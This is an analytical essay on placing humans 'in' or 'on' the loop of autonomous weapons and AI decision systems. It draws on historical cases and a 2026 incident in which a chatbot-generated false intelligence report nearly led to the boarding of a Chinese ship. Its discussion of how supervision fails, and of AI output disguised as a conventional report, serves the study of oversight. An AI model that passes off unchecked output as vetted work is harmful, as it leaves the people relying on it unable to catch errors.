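# Human supervision in the loop and on the loop: where to place a person, and whether that person catches context a machine misses

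## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

Human supervision means giving a person some power over what an autonomous system does while it runs. The system may be a missile battery, a car or a program that grants loans. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers use three phrases for the person's role. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by default while the person watches and can stop or change what it does. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

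Supporters of human supervision often argue that people notice context, meaning facts that affect whether an action is right but lie outside the system's inputs or objective. For a missile battery, context includes a ceasefire under negotiation and the ownership of the building beside the target. The strength of this context argument in a given case depends partly on whether the person is in, on or out of the loop, because someone who notices the ceasefire a minute too late cannot prevent the launch.

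The loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. This changes the temperature it measures next, which makes the process a loop. If a householder instead reads a thermometer and turns a valve by hand, the householder is in the loop in the original, literal sense.

### Where the phrase came from

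The literal sense of being "in the loop" comes from control engineering, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. Beals (1952), of the US Office of Naval Research, wrote in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems* that more complex machines required closer cooperation between engineers and bioscientists. *The Man-Machine System Concept* (McRuer and Krendel, 1962) described a closed-loop system made up of a machine and an active human operator.

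Smith (1967) wrote "Man in the Loop", a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, for NASA. Smith treated the pilot as a component described by numbers, including a gain (how strongly the pilot responds to an error) and a reaction delay, normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. With those numbers an engineer could calculate whether aircraft and pilot together would fly stably. Early aircraft were unstable without the pilot's corrections. Once autopilots took over the stabilising, the pilot became mainly a "systems manager".

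Smith already saw the problem with a manager who mostly watches. A pilot in command must be able to interrupt any automatic function, but a pilot who does so must then fly, which is possible only if the pilot has been following the process closely. Smith also noted that an operator may need as long as 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to the behaviour of the thing under control, a delay that can be catastrophic in an emergency. Smith concluded that if pilots must stay ready to act as an essential part of the loop, designers may as well make them one, even where an automatic system could do the work efficiently. This is sensible advice for one pilot in one vehicle, but it helps less when automation is meant to let one person look after many machines.

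Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors, and examined how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Their report introduced a ten-step scale of automation that researchers still use.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a May 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft systems through 2047, contains a well-known description of the move from "in" to "on" the loop. The loop is the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making whose initials stand for observe, orient, decide and act. The planners expected that by 2047 machines would complete this cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds. People would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and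 sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for troops. The people monitoring would still be able to override the system instantly.

Those expectations are hard to reconcile. With Smith's shortest reaction delay, a tenth of a second, a machine that completes one cycle every microsecond gets through 100,000 cycles before the monitor can react. The monitor can still call off a mission that lasts for hours, but has no control over any single decision within it. The U.S. Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014, but the phrase stayed in use.

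*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report that called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, used these terms to classify robotic weapons by the part a person plays in the use of force. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. The report also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop, a qualification that people who borrow the labels often leave out. The classification therefore depended on what the operator could actually do.

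### The break between levels 5 and 6

The best-known wording of the ten-step scale comes from a 2000 article by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They also divided automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. For example, an air-defence system can automate the search for aircraft almost entirely while leaving the decision to shoot almost entirely to a person. The table paraphrases the scale and adds the person's role for a single action.

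| Level | What the computer does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop, by approval |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person objects within a limited time | On the loop, with a veto window |
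| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects the case for reporting | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, although the scale presents the change as one more increment of machine authority. If the operator faints, a level 5 machine does nothing because the approval never comes, while a level 6 machine goes ahead.

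The wording on a button is therefore a poor guide to a system's level. If a screen asks an operator to approve an action but the system goes ahead after thirty seconds without an answer, the system is at level 6, where the operator can veto the action but their approval isn't required.

In the bottom rows of the table, a person is strictly out of the loop only for the part of an action they can no longer prevent. Some actions take time, so a person who learns at level 7 that a robot has started to demolish a wall may still save half of it.

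### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the roles by cause and effect rather than position. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can step in and prevent, modify or override the output or the process itself. They call an approver *constitutive* of the decision and a watcher *corrective*, and compare the two to a gate and a switch.

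The word "effectively" in the definition settles a common doubt about whether an official who only signs off on a program's recommendations is in the loop. The program can print a recommendation without help, but the recommendation has no force until the official signs it, so the official is in the loop even when signing three hundred letters an hour without reading them. Baum and Laux accept this result because they mean the definition to describe a structure without endorsing it.

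A supervisor who sees no fault and does nothing has made no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux argue that the watching still has value, because a defective output would have been stopped. This value is hard to document because, on a day without faults, an alert supervisor and a sleeping one leave the same record of outputs. When a supervisor does step in, that person becomes necessary to the one outcome that results. Baum and Laux therefore separate a person's role in the process as a whole from their role in a single result. A supervisor who stopped one bad order last year was necessary to that result, but remains on the loop for all the other orders.

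If either of two duty officers can approve a launch, neither is individually necessary, so on a literal reading of the definition neither is in the loop. Letting H stand for the post rather than the person who fills it fixes this. Many systems also require approval only sometimes, as when a bank's software pays small sums at once and holds large ones for a clerk. These payments are best treated as two processes, with the clerk in the loop for the large sums and perhaps absent from the small ones.

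Supervision from on the loop comes in three forms, which differ in when the person can act:

- *Synchronous*, or live: the person watches the system work and can intervene before an output takes effect.
- *Asynchronous*, or after the fact: the person reads daily logs or carries out a weekly audit, and can change how the system behaves in future but not what it has already done.
- *Anticipatory*, or by limits set in advance: the person fixes constraints and authorisations before the system runs, and later revises them in the light of how it behaved.

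Supervision is live if the person can still prevent the output, however many hours that takes. Baum and Laux therefore class reviewing a batch of decisions before release as live supervision with a delay. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule about signatures. The reviewer is on the loop if the batch goes out on Friday unless they object, but in the loop if the batch waits until they release it.

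Setting limits in advance looks much like ordinary design, since every design choice constrains what a machine will do later. Baum and Laux distinguish it from design by requiring that the limits apply to a process in live use, that they suit a particular deployment, and that someone can revise them. They see more promise in setting limits than in live watching for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to follow each step. However, the person who sets the limits has to foresee the danger. If a ceasefire is announced in the afternoon, limits set that morning won't account for it unless someone revises them.

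A person who only reviews actions afterwards or sets limits in advance cannot stop an individual action. That person is out of the loop for the action, even though Baum and Laux place the same person on the loop for the process. It is safest to use "on the loop" without qualification only for live supervision.

Baum and Laux add a separate dimension for how a person thinks with a machine, since two people in the same causal position can think in very different ways. A judge who reads a computer's risk score can weigh it against the case file and the law, and could have reached a judgment without it. They call this relationship complementary. They call it hybrid when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay, because the surgeon could not have formed the same judgment without the overlay. The difference matters when the person is supposed to provide an independent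 check. In one of their examples, a clinician who has long supervised an intensive-care alarm system has come to see danger as the system's models represent it. The clinician can still overrule an alarm but has lost some of the independence that made overruling useful.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight", which the EU's AI Act uses, for people on the loop who are systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and who are placed so that they can substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. On their view, an approver is part of the process and oversees it only by taking on a further role. Most people would use the term more loosely and say that a bank clerk who refuses a suspicious transfer is exercising oversight. Baum and Laux are still right that a watcher who is ready to act may protect people better than an approver who approves everything.

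### The label depends on the decision

The same person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that drives itself some of the time. The car cannot change lanes until the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car reroutes around traffic by itself, but the driver can overrule it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no control over the braking itself. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the system is, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver supervises it by setting limits in advance.

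A driver who confirms a lane change and then only watches the car steer through it moves from in the loop to on the loop within a few seconds. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

Weapons show the same dependence, and many change category when an operator switches modes. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and aircraft. In manual mode, it tracks a target and recommends firing, but a sailor gives the order, which puts the sailor in the loop. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires by itself while the crew can order it to cease, which puts them on the loop. The value of that power depends on whether the crew can intervene in time. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a kilometre in three seconds, and a sailor who needs longer than that to understand the screen is out of the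 loop for that shot. The only decision left to a person is whether to use automatic mode at all, given the traffic in the area.

The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper must release each missile, so they are in the loop for the strike. If the radio link fails, the aircraft follows a route the crew loaded beforehand, and nobody can change its course until the link returns. Flying and striking therefore have different defaults, because without the crew the drone keeps flying but does not strike.

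Everyone is out of the loop when pressure sets off a landmine. The soldier who laid it chose the place, but under Baum and Laux's test, a choice that nobody can revisit is design, not supervision. With a Claymore, a mine that throws steel balls in one direction, the soldier is in the loop when firing it by hand and out of the loop when a tripwire sets it off.

In each case a person made a decision at some earlier point, such as switching on the gun or laying the mine. A manufacturer or a ministry can therefore say truthfully that a human was in the loop and mean only that a human started the process. For the context argument, the decision that matters is the last one a person can affect before harm occurs, because nobody can act on facts that emerge after it.

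### Whether there is a loop at all

Some researchers would rather drop the loop metaphor. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that it suits control systems but is misleading for decision systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or which patient a doctor sees first. They trace the confusion to two meanings of "in the loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting any action in return. A person in a control loop steers the machinery, with information coming in from sensors and instructions going back out.

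Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems have no such return path. Facts about a loan applicant may come from an employer, a credit agency and the records of thousands of earlier borrowers, and a refusal does not routinely go back to any of them. Calling someone a human in that loop suggests a pilot at the controls, when the person may only receive a copy of the decision. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", meaning language that puts a system in the best possible light. They also see a legal temptation to add a nominal human, who can take a system outside the EU data-protection rights that apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. They allow one real exception, interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback goes back into the system and improves it, though that loop was designed for learning rather than oversight.

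They support their suspicion with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones. This is evidence against the common assumption that adding a person improves a system. It is weaker evidence about whether a supervisor can catch a rare and serious error, because average performance doesn't measure how well disasters are prevented.

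The complaint about the missing return path does not undermine the causal definition, because nothing in Baum and Laux's definitions requires an output to come back as an input. They agree that the spatial image obscures more than it reveals, and keep "in" and "on" only as names for two causal roles. The complaint also does not apply to every system. A software agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is in a literal loop, since it responds to the results of its own actions, as a thermostat does.

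The rest of the critique still stands. For Wilson and colleagues, whether a machine waits for approval or acts until someone stops it is one dimension among many. Others include who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. Causal position doesn't determine any of these, so Baum and Laux's scheme puts an official who signs letters without reading them in the same category as a careful magistrate who studies every file. Still, the machine's default deserves more weight than it gets as one item on a long list, because it determines what the machine does when the supervisor is asleep, overwhelmed or cut off.

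Wilson and colleagues advise readers who meet the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether it refers to training or to live decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether any work shows that effect. Baum and Laux help make the question about effect precise by requiring an answer to name the decision and state what happens if the person does nothing. Evidence of the effect has to come from watching real supervisors at work.

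## What the person is there to notice

The context argument relies on a person stopping an action that is correct by the machine's own measure but wrong in its context. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. Some technically correct actions are wrong because of their political or social meaning.
2. The system lacks the facts that show this.
3. The supervisor has those facts.
4. The supervisor notices in time that they matter.
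5. The supervisor can stop the action.

If any one of these is false in a given setting, the argument fails there. If every technically correct action is also acceptable, there is nothing of this sort to catch. If the system has the facts and is designed to use them, it can hold back without help. A supervisor who knows no more than the machine will agree with it. One who recognizes the problem too late, or has no authority to intervene, cannot stop the action. Supervision may still be worthwhile in such a setting, because a person can catch plain malfunctions or carry legal responsibility, but those separate reasons may call for a different person in a different position.

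The supervisor also has to succeed at several steps in a row, and the failures compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor has the relevant facts in 80% of the cases where they matter, notices the error in time in 80% of those, and can stop the action in 80% of the cases noticed. This supervisor is fairly good at every step but catches only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the errors.

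The power to stop the action is the easiest of the five to take for granted. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of the US Navy's own Super Hornet fighters over the Red Sea for enemy missiles and fired at them, hitting one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. Someone called over a voice circuit to stop shooting. Word of a possible mistake then spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. People noticed the mistake too late, and without the order that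 would have stopped further shots.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume a human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally, and he doubts that real people are like this. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the critics don't need this assumption. The laws of war were designed around human capacities and limitations, it argues, so the law, though flawed, fits flawed people in a way that it may not fit machines.

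That may be a good defence of keeping people in war, but it does little to support the context argument, which requires someone who knows the relevant fact. But the context argument can hold even if much of Heller's scepticism is justified, because the supervisor doesn't have to be wiser than the machine overall, as long as the two miss different things.

### Kinds of context

"Context" covers several sorts of fact, and a person who is good at supplying one may be no use for another.

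- *Facts outside the sensors.* A guidance system can confirm a building's coordinates without showing who works there, which is how American aircraft came to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.
- *Very recent events.* British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic.
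- *How another state will read an act.* Searching a cargo ship is an ordinary naval task, but if the ship is Chinese, the government in Beijing may treat the search as a hostile act.
- *Unwritten limits on what superiors would accept.* Suppose a target satisfies every written rule, but a friendly country's foreign minister is due in the same city that evening. An experienced staff officer knows that headquarters would want a telephone call first, although no order requires one.
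- *Moral salience*, meaning that one feature of a situation outweighs everything else for a person who sees it. A sniper realises that the enemy's lookout is a small child.

Who occupies a building and whether a treaty exists are facts that anyone with the record can enter into a database. A person who hasn't heard the news has no advantage over the machine, as New Orleans shows. A person may have a more lasting advantage in predicting Beijing's reaction or a commander's patience, because that takes interpretation. But two experienced people may disagree, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which was right.

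Context can suggest that the machine has made a factual error, or it can give a reason to hold back even though the machine's facts are right. The context argument, as set out in the five conditions, is about holding back from a correct action, but its most famous example is mainly about factual error.

### Two officers in 1983

*Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, begins with the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring Oko, a Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Just after midnight Oko reported a launch, and then four more, at its highest level of confidence. Petrov's job was to report launches to his superiors, who would have only minutes to decide on a response. He told them that the system was malfunctioning. He was right; sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had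 triggered the alarm.

Petrov had both political and technical reasons for doubt, which retellings tend to conflate. The political reason was that a real surprise attack would have used far more than five missiles, because its purpose would have been to destroy the Soviet missiles on the ground. The technical reasons were that Oko was new and might have a fault, and that the ground-based radar operators he called for confirmation could see nothing.

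An engineer could have built the technical doubts into the system, for example with a rule that no satellite alarm counts as an attack until radar confirms it. Waiting for radar would use up part of the warning time, because radar detects a missile only once it has risen above the horizon, but the rule needs no political insight. The reasoning about five missiles is much harder to write down in advance. It depends on what the United States would have been trying to achieve, and an attacker might conceivably open with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

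Other parts of the political context pointed towards a real attack. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, including an American congressman. The Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. An officer who gave more weight to that month's news might have believed the warning.

By Scharre's account, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and went with his gut. At even odds, much depends on the consequences of each mistake. Wrongly reporting a malfunction would have delayed Soviet commanders by precious minutes, while wrongly reporting an attack could have started a nuclear war. Scharre observes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, but they could have told it to treat an uncertain alarm as false. Petrov deserves credit for being cautious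 when the instructions for his post favored the opposite.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, whereas Scharre writes that he called them to report a false alarm. In both accounts, people above him still had to order any launch, so he was one check among several. Nobody can know whether they would have believed a report of five missiles.

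The other famous case from that autumn is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs that Soviet air units in Eastern Europe had raised their alert. His commander asked whether American forces should do the same. Perroots advised against it because he thought the evidence did not yet justify it, and they waited. The exercise ended and the Soviet units stood down.

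Raising the alert would have been technically correct, because Soviet forces had become more ready and matching them is a standard precaution. But the way Soviet leaders interpreted it could have been disastrous. Leaders who suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would have seen real American forces preparing alongside the simulated ones. An automatic rule that answered each alert with an alert would have given them that evidence.

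But Perroots did not know about the Soviet suspicions. In a letter of January 1989 he wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given had he known at the time what he later learned. In a 1990 review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which examines American intelligence work for the White House, called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Some historians, including Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack during the exercise, in which case the danger was smaller than in the popular account. Either way, Perroots is a poor example of a supervisor who supplied missing context. He did the right thing without it because he was reluctant to escalate on thin evidence, and knowing more might have weakened that reluctance.

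### The girl with the goats

Scharre's own experience is a much clearer example. In the spring of 2004 he was an Army Ranger in a sniper team that climbed overnight to a position near the Afghanistan–Pakistan border to watch for Taliban fighters. At daybreak a farmer in the village below saw their heads above the rocks. Soon a girl of five or six came up the slope with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, glancing at them repeatedly. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it was a radio she was using to report their position. After she left, Taliban fighters came up a fold in the mountainside, and the team fought them off. The gunfire drew a hostile crowd of villagers, and the team called for extraction.

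As Scharre reads the laws of war, the girl was a lawful target. Those laws set no minimum age for combatants, and someone who scouts for the enemy is taking part in the fighting. When the team later reviewed the mission and discussed what they would do differently, no one brought up shooting her. They all knew it would have been wrong. Scharre told Freethink in an interview that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war would have killed her.

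In this case the action was correct by a technical standard but still wrong. The soldiers saw this at once, with time to spare, and nothing would happen unless they chose to fire. They had no special knowledge of Afghan politics and didn't need it, because the decisive fact, that she was a small child, was in plain view. Morally important facts like this may be the most dependable kind of context a supervisor can bring, provided the supervisor sees a child rather than a symbol on a map.

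The same feature weakens the example. If the decisive fact is visible, a camera can record it and a designer can forbid attacks on anyone who looks like a child. The robot in the story kills the girl because its imagined programmers gave it only the legal rule. Scharre can answer that designers won't foresee every case of this kind, and that the next may involve something they didn't think to forbid. This is a reasonable answer, but the argument then depends on unforeseen situations rather than on machines being unable to notice that someone is a child.

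Restraint also put the team in danger, because the girl's report brought an attack that could have killed them. A supervisor with a different sense of duty to the soldiers might at least have hesitated, and whether the choice was right doesn't depend on its having turned out well. The story is also about soldiers making their own decision, with no machine present. Applying it to supervision means assuming that a person watching a robot's camera feed, perhaps along with several other feeds, would have seen what the men on the mountain saw.

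### An argument from a mistake

Some soldiers who have watched the technology improve still argue for human judgement. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay published in October by the Modern War Institute at West Point, starts from a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ramos's Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

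Ramos nevertheless concludes that handing such decisions to machines would be a mistake. Lethal autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. Close combat on the ground is different because the enemy hides among civilians and tries to deceive. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers read intent, behaviour and social cues, while a computer compares arrays of pixels with statistical patterns. He writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", and he thinks more data and computing power will not close this gap.

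His story does little to support this strong claim about machines. Ramos was there, he had years of training in doctrine, and nothing could happen without his order, yet his judgement did not save the two Rangers. He didn't know the true position of the people in the sights, and everyone he could ask had the same wrong picture. He concedes that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. In that case, a machine would have alerted a person to something the person had missed, rather than the other way round.

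The essay is more persuasive as a case against removing people than as evidence that they notice context. A human decision-maker and a machine that points out contradictions could make up for each other's weaknesses, and Ramos would welcome this. A person is also needed in charge because somebody has to be able to take responsibility, as Ramos did when he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. But a person can accept responsibility for a strike without having been able to see that it was wrong.

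### The Chinese ship

A more recent incident involved modern AI and the kind of political danger the context argument describes. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

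The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

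Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air. Officials dug "deeper into the report" only just before the operation, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation was called off. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

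This case offers some support to both sides. People did stop the operation before anyone boarded the ship, but two things helped them. Nothing could happen until commanders gave the order, so any pause for doubt also delayed the action. A cargo ship is also slow, which left time for a second look that an incoming missile would not have allowed. Mistakenly searching some other country's freighter might have ended in an apology, while an armed boarding of a Chinese one risked a confrontation between two nuclear powers. A chatbot can identify a cargo without considering these political stakes.

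The incident also counts as evidence against the argument, because people were in the loop throughout and the error still went uncaught until aircraft were in the air. The chatbot had no power to board the ship. An analyst accepted its answer, and commanders then accepted the analyst's report. Officials eventually found the fault, a false statement about cargo, by examining the underlying intelligence. This resembles Petrov's call to the radar operators more than his reasoning about five missiles. Given what was known about the cargo, boarding the ship would have been wrong even on technical grounds, so the incident is better evidence for checking sources than for relying on a supervisor's political sense.

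Petrov knew that he was looking at the output of a new machine, whereas the second use of AI gave the officers who planned the boarding a document in a familiar form. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that this apparently made flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

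A supervisor can hardly question a machine whose involvement is hidden. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI throughout the nuclear command system may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch decision does not address this risk.

CNN's coverage doesn't explain how the error came to light, as Keating notes, and this is the most important gap in the story. The retellings conflict on who found it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst did, while the passage Slashdot quotes credits officials and names such an analyst as the report's author. Nobody has said publicly who first asked for a closer look, or why.

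The lesson depends heavily on what prompted the check. Perhaps someone considered what boarding a Chinese ship would mean and therefore demanded better evidence. That would support the context argument, since political awareness would have led to the check even though the fault itself was technical. Perhaps a routine review before any boarding found the fault, and would have done so just as well for a ship from any country. Or perhaps one officer happened to know something about the vessel, and a different officer would have been on duty another day. Routine review is the least certain of the three to rely on elsewhere in the military because, as Schuler relates, CNN found that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates.

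### The catches people remember

All these stories reached the public because something dramatic happened or nearly happened. Petrov's stayed secret until the 1990s, Perroots's letter became public decades after he wrote it, and the Chinese ship came to light only because four people talked to CNN. Measuring how often supervisors catch errors of context requires both the number of catches and the number of chances to make one. The stories provide a few of the catches, but nobody has counted the times a person could have noticed an error and didn't.

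Without that count, the stories are consistent with almost any level of reliability. Ten known catches could be ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand. Some misses become famous, such as the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but only because many people died. A wrongly refused loan or a raid on the wrong house may never be recorded as a failure of supervision, because the person who approved it still believes it was correct.

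The record of nuclear false alarms is also skewed because it cannot include a miss that destroyed civilisation, since no one would be left to record it. Suppose there had been five alarms, each of which would have led to all-out war unless someone caught it, and each had a one in two chance of being caught. Civilisation would have had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving all five. If it did survive, historians would find five catches in five alarms, just as they would if supervisors never failed. In real alarms, one person's mistake is less likely to lead to war because several people usually stand between a warning and a launch, but the historical record is still biased in this way.

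Needless interventions are also missing from the famous stories. When a supervisor blocks a sound action because of an unjustified political worry, nobody can easily show that the action should have gone ahead, because it never happened. An officer who dismissed every alarm on principle would have been right on the night of 26 September, just as Petrov was. A catch counts in favour of a supervisor's judgement only if the same supervisor would have let a correct warning through, and the stories contain no test of that.

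Some military AI errors appear to have gone undisclosed. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Days after the story broke, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate both the ship incident and the Minab strike. They also asked the investigators to determine whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had not been made public, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

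## Whether the person has the right context

The context argument works only if the supervisor knows the facts that make an action wrong. In three attacks that killed civilians, people chose the target and gave the order, and someone on the attacking side had information that should have prevented the attack. In 1988, a ship's crew off Iran misread their screens because of what they knew about the day's dangers. In Belgrade in 1999, every reviewer relied on records with the same error. At Minab in 2026, an analyst had entered the correction years earlier in a system that the target planners did not use.

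### A climbing airliner

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the ship had opened fire after the gunboats turned their guns on its helicopter. Minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes after takeoff the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

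The crew had plenty of context. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. An officer who didn't know this would have been badly prepared.

The ship's instruments showed an ordinary flight. Aircraft answer radar signals with coded replies. Airliners reply in a format called Mode III, and only military aircraft use Mode II. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the ship's data tapes recorded a steady climb and a continuous Mode III reply. But members of the crew reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988),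 led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concludes that the code most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, picked up because an operator had left a console pointed at the airfield. From then on the crew treated the airliner as a fighter. One petty officer reported that it was descending towards the ship when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet.

The crew had chances to correct the mistake. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable and didn't find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the command centre, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The flight took off at 10:17 Bandar Abbas time, which was 9:47 on the ship. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Then the forward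 gun jammed. Rogers ordered a hard turn to aim the aft gun at the boats, and loose objects flew across the room. He decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible air threat.

Fogarty concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. He thought that after the Mode II report, the petty officer had unknowingly fitted the evidence to the attack the crew expected. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment".

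It was reasonable to expect trouble, but the expectation did damage by altering the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Rogers thought an attacker and an airliner equally likely, given what he knew that morning. Suppose also that an airliner is ten times as likely as an attacker to climb steadily, and an attacker ten times as likely as an airliner to descend towards the ship. If the petty officer correctly reports a climb, the chance of an attack falls to 1 in 11. If he reports a descent because he expects an attack, it rises to 10 in 11. The expectation is then counted twice, once in the captain's own estimate and again in a report he takes to be independent radar evidence.

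The reported descent may instead have come from a reused track number. The ship's computer first labelled the airliner 4474, then relabelled it 4131 to match another ship's label. The old number passed to an American aircraft many miles away, which was descending, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. This doesn't explain the Mode II report. Distortion by expectation and the reused number may both have played a part, but they call for different remedies. Training might reduce the distortion, whereas the reused number is a fault in the display.

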